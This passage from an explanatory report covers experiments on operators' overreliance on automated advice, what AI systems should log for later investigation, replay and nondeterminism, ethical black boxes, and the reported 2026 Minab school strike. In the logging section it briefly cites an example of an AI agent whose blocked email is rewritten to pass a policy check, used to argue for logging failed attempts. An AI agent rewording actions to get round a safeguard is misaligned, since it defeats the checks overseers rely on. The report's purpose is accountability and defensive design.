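People also adjust how carefully they check. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a version of the same task with software that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. All of them saw the aims and a summary of the reasoning, and half also saw how the software had calculated its scores. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information was accurate, and accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if they got both right.

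The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. People who saw only the summary had a lower hit rate when the software was less reliable, and the fuller display removed that difference. With it, people could judge the case in front of them instead of relying on the software's poor record.

People using the fuller display rejected 76 per cent of wrong advice from the less reliable software but only 65 per cent from the more reliable software. Gegoff and colleagues think participants probably checked the more reliable software less because it was usually right. Checking less is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves operators least prepared for a mistake by a system they have learned to trust.

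### Letting operators ask for the reasons

If people skim explanations that appear automatically, they might read more carefully when they have asked for one. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which the advice was right 80 per cent of the time. Students completed some missions with the basic display, some with the full one, and some with a choice between the two.

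Letting students choose when to see the full display did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them a display that the experimenters had chosen. Students asked for the full display on 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and about a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, they asked more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. A button marked "show reasons" is therefore not a reliable way to prevent overreliance, although it might still help reduce clutter.

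The result is less decisive because the full display did little in these experiments, so letting people choose it could not have helped much either. In the first experiment, the full display raised students' acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent, but it did not speed up their decisions or help them tell correct advice from incorrect. In the second, it sped up their decisions but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

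Practice may explain part of this. In the second experiment, the full display made no difference during the first 50 missions. In the last 50, students who had it were faster, accepted more right advice and were better at telling right advice from wrong than students with the basic display. Each group had only about 29 people, but it is plausible that people have to learn to read an explanation. If so, a short trial could underestimate how much a good display helps.

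Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of their laboratory's experiments. On average, fuller displays led to faster decisions, better discrimination, lower workload and more trust. They also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and did not help them reject wrong advice. This is the best summary of the Australian work, but all six experiments used the same or a very similar task, so the results may be specific to that task.

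### Information without a recommendation

Some researchers argue that recommendations may be part of the problem, and that software should show only its analysis so that operators have to think about the choice themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 142 students that varied the recommendation and the analysis separately. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the software's scores, and some saw the scores and how they were calculated. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

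Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent. Extra information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but it is only a hint, because the effect of information with a recommendation was not significantly different, statistically, from its effect without one. Students did examine the information a little more closely when they had no recommendation, judging its accuracy correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they had one. That difference is too small to justify redesigning a control room.

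The timings are more useful. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without the extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. Most of the delay came from the partial version, which took 19.9 seconds, compared with 15.7 for the version that showed the calculation. Showing the calculation probably saved students from doing it themselves. A finding that more transparency is faster can therefore depend on the comparison, because a full explanation may be quicker to use than a partial one but no quicker than none. The students with extra information also knew they would have to judge its accuracy after each choice, which may have slowed them down.

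### Confidence labels

A short label such as "highly confident" takes far less time to read than a set of graphs. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw such a label on every recommendation. The experimenters told them that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and the advice was right at those rates.

The labels gave no overall benefit in accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they did not make the fuller display more useful. They changed how readily students agreed with the advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. When the software was somewhat confident rather than highly confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice (74 per cent compared with about 64) but also accepted less of the right advice (87 per cent compared with 91).

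The numbers on the labels help to explain this. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a low label was a reason for students to check the advice more carefully, but not enough reason to reject it. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, and pilots who saw the confidence level were less prone to overreliance. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well in that experiment but would have worked badly in the Australian one.

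Labels may also be more useful to busy people. Experiments with graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", have found benefits when participants were doing another task at the same time. The Australian students had only one task, so they had time to check the advice whatever the label.

### Results from other laboratories

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. They found the benefits of transparency clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could intervene. When people only watched a system, the effects were unclear.

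In some experiments in the review, explanations led people to reject more wrong proposals as well as accept more right ones, which the Australian experiments mostly did not find. Even among experiments in which people responded to proposals, some people became faster and others slower. Workload usually stayed the same or fell, but in one experiment it rose, apparently because the explanation added text to read. The Australian displays relied on symbols and bars, which may be why they saved time.

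According to the review, no experiment found that greater transparency made decisions less accurate. However, Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the review also cites, as finding that it did. In their account, greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. The disagreement matters because an average accuracy figure can conceal this harm.

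The review also included only peer-reviewed work. Experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish, so the review may somewhat overstate how much explanations help.

### Less time to decide

The students in the 2024 experiment usually finished well within their 25 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft varied the time people had to decide in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024). According to a summary in a 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display did not make up for the harm that either time pressure or a second task did to people's use of the advice.

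A designer can also change when the advice appears. If the operator sees it before forming her own view, it may act as an anchor, a starting point from which she adjusts. Under time pressure she is likely to stop adjusting sooner. If she has to answer before seeing the advice, she can compare it with her own view, but she needs more time.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements using online volunteers. Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing its medicine. For example, brain fog might imply low blood pressure, which together with three other symptoms might point to tranquillisers. The AI recommended a medicine and gave an intermediate step as its reason, such as "low blood pressure", which people could check against the rules. It recommended the best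 medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. The recommended time on the timers was 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. The accuracy score gives half a point for choosing an inferior medicine. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

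| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No time pressure** | | | |
| No advice | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice before own answer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Time pressure** | | | |
| No advice | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice before own answer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first and similarly accurate, but their overreliance rose from 41 to 59 per cent. Time pressure therefore made advice more dangerous, but also more valuable, because people without advice did much worse under pressure.

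By a rough calculation from these averages, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift under time pressure and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first treats about 22 and scores about 17. But the person who sees the advice first also follows about 7 bad recommendations, compared with 4 for the other. Showing the advice first could well be better in a clinic with a long queue, but it is a poor choice where one bad decision can outweigh many good ones.

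The operator may not be able to control the order of the advice anyway. The 14 extra seconds would use up all the time available at the port battery. A simpler decision would take less time, and part of the delay came from the design, since the timer allowed 20 seconds for reconsidering each answer. But an operator with only a few seconds to read anything would not have time to decide twice.

The evidence that time pressure increases overreliance is not entirely consistent. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51 to 56 per cent under pressure, which was not statistically significant. The researchers noticed that people kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which would have made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment they gave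 each person only one condition, and overreliance rose clearly under pressure. Cao and colleagues had earlier found that people who had already answered and had little time to reconsider usually relied on the advice less.

Every recommendation in both experiments came with a reason, so the results show that people overrelied on explained advice, but not whether the explanations increased or reduced that overreliance.

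### People who overrely

People also vary widely around these averages. When Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two halves by overreliance, the half that overrelied less generally did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. The other half did not do so under time pressure. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would fall into during the next ten, but personality questionnaires were not a significant predictor. An instructor would probably learn more by watching someone use the system in a simulator than by giving them a questionnaire.

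The best order may differ between the half of participants who tended to overrely on advice and the rest. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who tended to overrely scored about 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The others did equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. A system could therefore withhold its advice until the operator has answered, but only for operators who tend to overrely and only on difficult cases. However, this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not test a system that adapted in this way. Such a system would also need to identify difficult cases, which may be the ones it gets wrong.

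### From students to trained crews

These experiments use students and online volunteers because a laboratory can recruit hundreds of them and show each one dozens of mistakes. But their work differs from a crew's in ways that could alter the results. The Australian students were told after every mission whether they had been right, while a crew on watch often can't find out. The students also had no other duties and lost part of a bonus when they made a mistake. Crews have more practice and know their equipment better, but they also have orders, colleagues and habits from training.

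The direction of the difference is hard to predict. The Army had trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system, which would encourage overreliance. But the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who tried a replica targeting aid tended to resist its advice, so a display that made them more willing to agree might have corrected their underreliance.

Few studies have tested professionals. Of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 used people without relevant expertise and only four used experts, who in two cases included ordinary car drivers. Some of the 17 had as few as ten participants. In one of the four, airline pilots assessed software's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. When the software was more transparent, the pilots checked its plans less. This saves time when a plan is sound, but it could also lead professionals to rely on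 the software too much. Licensed nuclear operators benefited from information built into their main displays, but not from separate displays about software running the whole plant.

Tatasciore and colleagues read the studies of experts more favourably, concluding that they have generally supported transparency, including in ship navigation, but they advise care where decisions are urgent. They also note that experts often supervise a system and step in when necessary, instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time. A hit rate measured on students choosing between two vehicles does not directly predict performance in that kind of work.

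Fuller displays may therefore increase agreement in any crew, but an organisation should not rely on these percentages for its own. As with reading times, it has to measure the effect itself. It should compare the same advice with and without an explanation, in the shortest time its crew is likely to have, and report the two rates separately.

Such a trial needs about 385 pieces of wrong advice for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct rejections from 60 to 50 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, that means about 1,540 decisions per display, and more in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If only 1 per cent is wrong, as it might be in service, the trial needs about 38,500. Testers will therefore have to include a far higher share of wrong advice than the real system gives. But the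 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that people who see more mistakes also catch a larger share of them, so a crew will probably catch a larger share in the trial than on watch.

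## Recording what a later explanation will need

Some mistakes will get past any crew, and somebody will then have to find out why the system made them. An investigator can repeat a test but can't recover a radar reading that the software discarded a second after using it. The organisation therefore has to decide, before anything goes wrong, what to record. The law gives it little help. Mahale points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) that the EU AI Act's logging duty sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification. A sensible list for the port battery might look like this:

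| What to keep | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, including any gaps | What could the software detect, and was the radar working? |
| Stored data, with its source and age | Was the list of friendly flights up to date? |
| Model version and settings | Which software was running, with which thresholds and identification codes? |
| Outputs and rejected alternatives | Why "missile" rather than "aircraft", and how close was it? |
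| What the operator's screen showed | What did she know, and from what moment? |
| What the operator did, and when | Did she approve, override or do nothing? |
| The time on every device's clock | Which came first, the launch or the override? |

The last row is easy to neglect. Suppose the battery's clock runs 4 seconds slow and the operator's console keeps correct time. She presses the override at 12:00:07 and the battery fires at 12:00:09, but logs the launch as 12:00:05. An investigator who compares the two logs will conclude that she pressed the override two seconds too late, when in fact she pressed it two seconds before the launch and the battery fired anyway.

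The recorder should save what the operator's screen showed, because it may not match what the software computed. A label can arrive late over a bad link, and a display may hide results below some confidence level. The recorder should also save any explanation shown on the screen. An explanation made by random sampling may come out differently when recomputed, and the investigator needs the one the operator saw.

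Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that leaving out one kind of information can make a question impossible to answer, however much else the log contains. If the rules require an operator's approval before each launch and the log has no field for approvals, investigators can't tell from it whether the crew followed the rules. The log also needs to include failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent (software that carries out a chain of actions by itself) tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. A log of only the final email wouldn't show whether the agent was getting round the rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends logging the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

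### Why a replay can fail

To replay a decision, investigators run the recorded inputs through the same software and check that they get the same output. They can then change one input and see what difference it makes. If the output varies even when they change nothing, they can't tell which differences their own changes caused.

Rerunning a system on the same inputs can produce a different decision. One cause is that many planners and language models (systems trained to produce text) choose partly at random. They usually take their random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Saving the seed takes little storage, but it reproduces the decision only if the software uses the numbers in the same order, and a change made by the investigator may alter that order. It is safer to save each random draw with the step that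 used it.

Mahale demonstrates the value of those draws with a chain of four steps, in which the first has no effect on the outcome and the second largely determines it. In his main example, when an investigator redoes one step and makes new draws for all the later ones, the outcome falls by 0.5 on average whether that step is the first or the second, because redoing the first also redraws the second. If the investigator reuses the recorded draws for the later steps, the first step's measured effect drops to zero and the second's stays at 0.5. Even then, the second step's measured effect is zero on about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out.

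Software changes are a more ordinary problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new drivers, libraries and versions of the underlying framework can alter results even when the random seed is fixed. A logged version number is useful only while somebody still has that version, so the organisation should archive the whole working set of trained weights, settings, drivers and libraries.

Engineers also fail to record inputs they don't know about. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one language model's standard template inserted the date into its instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the model received different text for the same question. This caused differences on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts in comparisons between processors that would otherwise have matched, and looked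 like a hardware fault. The remedy is to save the input exactly as the model received it, after the software has added, resized or converted anything.

Even then, hardware differences remain. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different processor models split them differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests handled together). According to Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent across these combinations.

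*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the number of requests in a batch can change how the processor does its arithmetic. On a shared server, the answer an officer receives may therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the server. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, so the log should include the batch size, the processor model and the number of processors.

Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to do the arithmetic in a fixed order. They tested seven calculations on three types of processor. Their method gave identical results on all three every time, while an earlier remedy that only made the rounding finer never did. The new method covers the layers that do most of a language model's arithmetic, but not every part of the model.

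Most of these differences are tiny, and they change a decision only when two options are nearly tied. A battery that scored "missile" at 87 per cent and "aircraft" at 12 will almost certainly give the same label on any processor, but one that scored them at 49.9 and 49.8 may not. Such close calls are likely to be over-represented among disputed cases. Saving the raw scores takes a few bytes and shows the investigator whether the decision was close. For more complicated agents, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) questions whether full replay is practical, and proposes reconstructing what information the agent had and rerunning only the fixed rules that allowed or blocked its actions.

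### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that nobody had yet settled what such a box should record, how often, for how long, or how to keep the data private. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes trial versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

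*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft specification for robots that interact with people. The box stores time-stamped sensor readings, the movements the robot ordered and those it actually made, and a code for each decision, with room for a reason. It records both its own time and the robot's. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't interfere with the robot. Taken strictly, that also stops the robot from consulting the box to answer "Why did you just do that?", one of the uses the specification proposes.

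The draft makes nearly all the useful fields optional, presumably because robots carry different equipment. A manufacturer could therefore follow the format without recording any of the robot's decisions. Apart from a heading with the size, date and time, a record of the robot's operation must contain only the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number computed from the record to show whether it has been corrupted.

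Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives their usual capacity as 17 to 25 hours, compared with as little as 30 seconds for the event recorder in a car. Both kinds sit in a rugged case, whereas the 2022 draft describes a software module and leaves the hardware to others. The bigger difference is that an autonomous system's recorder also has to capture the reasons for a decision. When a pilot turns an aircraft, the recorder stores the movement of the controls, and investigators can often ask the pilot for the reason, but they can't interview a neural network. The IEEE Standards Association complains in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* that driverless cars had only simple event recorders, which showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

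In February 2024, Winfield's group tested the recorder in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, while he was lifting a box alone, the exoskeleton froze and the box hit his face. Two investigators who had not seen these events interviewed the cast and examined the recorder's log, which contained 12 readings for each second.

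The team explained the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero at the moment of the fall, which they correctly attributed to a loss of power. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros, so they later recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. They could not explain the scuffle with confidence. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but a real, unplanned fault had lost the data from the muscle sensors.

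The investigators also found the log hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or animate it. They wished they had studied the data before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they recognised that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. We can't tell from this study how much the box adds to an investigation, because there was only one staged accident and no second team working without the box for comparison.

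### IEEE 7001-2021

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, turned some of these ideas into requirements in IEEE 7001-2021, which it describes as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2021). "Transparency" here includes records and manuals as well as displays. The standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the group that drafted the standard, gives a shortened version of the draft levels for robots. Its levels for investigators follow, and each includes those before it.

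| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

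The exoskeleton's investigators were asking for level 5. Level 4 is the difficult one for a neural network, which can log only the output of a post-hoc method. Some of the standard's drafters worried about logging reasons at all, because an explanation generated by the system is an interpretation and can introduce errors. The original inputs are more useful to an investigator than a stored reason with nothing to check it against, because the investigator can work out reasons from the inputs.

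A supplier's claim to "comply with IEEE 7001" means very little by itself, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups. Under the draft, a robot with a decent user manual would qualify even if it recorded nothing. A buyer has to name the level she wants for each group. She also needs her own list of what to record, because the shortened levels for investigators do not include the software version or what the operator's screen showed.

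### How much storage it takes

Video takes up nearly all the space. If the river drone carries six cameras, each producing 5 megabits a second, they produce 13.5 gigabytes of video an hour. Ten decision records a second, at 2 kilobytes each, come to 72 megabytes an hour. A one-terabyte drive that overwrites its oldest contents would hold about three days of video, or 19 months of decision records.

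A rolling buffer combines the two. The drone saves every decision record permanently but continuously overwrites its video, keeping only the last 60 seconds (225 megabytes). When something triggers the recorder, such as a sudden change of course or a pilot's override, it saves that minute and the next 30 seconds, 337.5 megabytes in all. With 20 triggers in 24 hours of flying, the drone stores 6.75 gigabytes of video and 1.7 gigabytes of decision records, compared with 324 gigabytes for continuous video. Event recorders in cars work similarly. A definition quoted in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) limits them to information from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision.

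If nothing triggers the recorder, the video is gone a minute later. Suppose the drone turns west smoothly and with high confidence, and the pilot doesn't intervene, so no trigger fires. Three weeks later, when the neighbouring state complains about its border, the investigator finds a decision record that reads "storm ahead, 91%". Without the video, he can report the software's output but can't check whether there was a storm or only glare on the water. A trigger based on low confidence is particularly risky, because it will miss mistakes made with high confidence. A short buffer also misses slow causes, such as a sensor that began to drift ten minutes earlier.

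The drone can limit the loss with little extra storage. Saving one randomly chosen minute of video every hour would add 225 megabytes an hour and give the investigator footage of ordinary flying to compare with the accident. Recording continuously from a single camera at a tenth of its normal data rate would add the same amount. Video at these rates loses detail when it is compressed, so a replay made from it may not match the original decision. For each change of course, the drone should therefore save the exact picture that the network received, which is about 150 kilobytes for a small colour image.

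### Records that someone may destroy, capture or withhold

A military drone's recorder may be lost with the aircraft. A rugged case helps, but not if the wreck is at the bottom of the sea or behind enemy lines, so the drone should transmit part of its record during flight. Its decision records need 160 kilobits a second, ten times what a 16-kilobit radio link can carry. A 50-byte message each time the decision changes would fit easily, although it would record the drone's decision but not the evidence behind it. Transmitting can also reveal the drone's position, and jamming is most likely in the last moments before an attack, when the record matters most to an investigator.

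An enemy who recovers a drone's recorder may learn what the sensors can detect and what the software mistakes for a missile. Public-key encryption can prevent much of this, because the drone carries only the key that encrypts records, while the key that decrypts them is kept at base. Automatic erasure would add protection, but the software could misclassify a crash as a capture and erase the evidence of its own failure.

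People on the operator's own side can also alter a record. Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale that runs from none to logs that allow only additions, then logs linked by hashes, then logs with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and changing one character of the record changes the code. If each record contains the hash of the one before, anyone who alters record 500 must also rewrite every later record to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log can do this undetected unless the drone has been sending its latest hash to someone else. A 256-bit hash takes 16 thousandths of a second to send over the 16-kilobit link. The checksum in the 2022 black-box draft gives no such protection, because a forger can compute a new one. An intact chain of hashes proves only that nobody has changed the records since they were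 written, so a faulty sensor's readings will verify as well as accurate ones.

Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it happened and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for an officer reading advice, but this design puts the recorder in the path of the action, so a fault in the recorder could delay or block it. The ethical black box avoids this risk because it only receives data from the robot, but it may miss anything the robot fails to send.

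Privacy is a bigger problem with police records. A cleaning robot can do its job without storing anyone's face, but a police drone films everyone in the street, and its software may need their faces as input. A rolling buffer helps by deleting footage of most bystanders within a minute, but it may also delete the only evidence for a man who complains a week later that the drone followed him home. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that rules on keeping and deleting data must balance the needs of an investigation against data protection, but the balance is hard to set in advance. A police force could keep the footage encrypted until the deadline for complaints has passed, and let officers open it only if there is a complaint or an accident.

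The police force or army that holds the record is often the one that the record could embarrass. The people under investigation should not be able to delete entries. An independent body should hold a copy where secrecy allows, and investigators should be cleared to see it. Digital forensics already has procedures for copying evidence and for documenting everyone who has held it (the chain of custody). *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of research, found that such measures supported clearer accountability, but that studies rarely tested the whole process from incident to report.

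An army can withhold a flight record however the recorder is designed. But if an outside inspectorate received a hash of the record for every minute of the flight, the army can't plausibly claim that the recorder was switched off, and a court that obtains the record years later can check that it is the original.

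## Reconstructing a decision after the event

Three weeks after the river drone crossed the border, the investigator has its decision record, the picture its network received just before the turn, and an archived copy of the software. The main danger is settling on a cause before testing it, so he should work in a fixed order. He first preserves the records, builds a timeline, and separates what the drone received from what it computed and what people did. He then replays the decision and changes one factor at a time. He states the cause only after these tests.

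### From the records to a cause

To preserve the records, the investigator has to stop any automatic deletion and work only on copies. He has to preserve the reference data that the software consulted as well as its logs. If an engineer reasonably corrects a wrong map entry the morning after an accident, an investigator who opens the map a week later will find nothing wrong with it. He also needs evidence that the drone's owner doesn't control, such as the weather service's radar images for that afternoon. He should interview the pilot soon, while she remembers, and again once he has read the data.

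The timeline gives a source for every event and labels what type of event it was.

| Time | Event | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Camera picture shows a bright patch on the river | Received | Saved picture |
| 14:02:10 | Weather radar shows clear air ahead | Received | Sensor log |
| 14:02:11 | Network reports "storm ahead, 91%" and the drone turns west | Computed | Decision record |
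| 14:02:12 | Screen shows "storm cell ahead" | Computed | Screen recording |
| 14:02:22 | Pilot lets the turn continue | Done by a person | Console log |
| 14:09:40 | Drone crosses the border | Result | Position log |

The third column shows where the error occurred. Here the drone received accurate information but made the wrong inference from it. If the radar had shown a storm that didn't exist, the same turn would have been a sound response to a bad reading, and retraining the network would not have fixed the problem.

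Next he replays the decision. If the drone doesn't turn west in the replay because the log lacks something the software used, he can still describe what happened but can't test why.

Suppose the replay works. When he paints out the glare on the river, the drone flies on. When he restores the glare and gives the drone a full battery, it still turns. So the turn depended on the glare, not the battery. To find out whether glare is usually enough, he adds the same bright patch to 20 pictures from Monday's uneventful flight. The drone turns in 14 of them, so something else about Tuesday's picture, perhaps haze, may have helped.

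If the picture contained both glare and a dark cloud, and either was enough to cause the turn, the system would still turn with only one of them removed, so the investigator also has to test removing both together.

An investigator can't rerun the pilot's decision. The best alternative is to test other pilots in a simulator with the same screen. If 3 of 12 take back the controls, but 9 of another 12 do so when the screen adds "radar clear", the absence of those words probably mattered. That still doesn't prove that the original pilot would have noticed them.

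The investigator's report should keep these findings separate. The tests show that glare caused the turn. A fuller message could plausibly have led the pilot to intervene. If an engineer says another month of testing would have exposed the fault, that is only an opinion until somebody checks whether the testers had planned to fly over sunlit water.

### Hindsight, and the search for a single cause

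Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People he had told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

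The investigator of the drone incident knows about the border, so the bright patch immediately looks like glare to him. He can allow for this by mixing the pilot's screen with 30 others and showing each for ten seconds to pilots who haven't heard about the incident. If most of them let the turn continue, the pilot reacted much as her colleagues would have, and disciplining her would not remove the cause.

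Hindsight also makes an incident look more like the result of a single cause than it was. The drone crossed the border because it turned west, and it turned because its network misclassified glare as a storm. The network made that error because its training pictures included little sunlit water. The contractor had filmed them in winter because the contract began in November. All of these explanations may be true, and a change to any one of these causes might have prevented the incident. The "root cause" is often just the point at which people stopped asking why, and they tend to stop at an answer that blames another department.

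The RAF's Board of Inquiry avoided this in the Tornado case by listing eight contributory factors. But a long list of small mistakes by different offices can make none of them seem answerable for the deaths. For each factor, the investigator should therefore say who could have changed it and what they knew at the time.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Other counts range from 168 to nearly 200. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

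Outsiders quickly established a good deal about the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. Amnesty International USA used video, photographs of missile fragments, satellite images and interviews to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk. But Amnesty International UK explains that researchers could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet. None of this evidence could show why the school was on an American target list.

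Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In July, members of Congress called for its publication, Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий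 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic.

Nearly everything the public knows about the internal causes therefore comes from anonymous sources, and most of it comes from one news organisation. Bloomberg reported on the inquiry in June and September, the Los Angeles Times ran both articles, and other outlets retold them. A reader could easily find five headlines and think that five newsrooms had confirmed the story. The sources for the September article include officials directly involved in the inquiry, who are well placed to know. But they said they could share only some of what they knew, and we don't know what they left out.

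### The Maven Smart System

American planners managed their targets with Maven, software made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data on one screen, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Planners can use it to compile and rank targets, choose weapons and follow a strike from first proposal to launch. Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but reports differ on whether Claude mainly summarises documents or also ranks targets.

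The name Maven can cause confusion, because Project Maven began as an effort to make computers recognise objects in drone footage. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, because the building had been on file for years and nobody needed software to find it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which the military selects in advance and keeps on a list.

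Maven gave advice, and people made the decision to strike. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently choosing to attack the school. It also quotes Cooper as saying that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when.

### The reported chain of events

The basis for each entry matters as much as the entry itself.

| When | What reportedly happened | Basis |
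|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders finish walls and entrances that separate the school from the naval compound | Satellite images on public sale |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several more times, and nobody corrects the database | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
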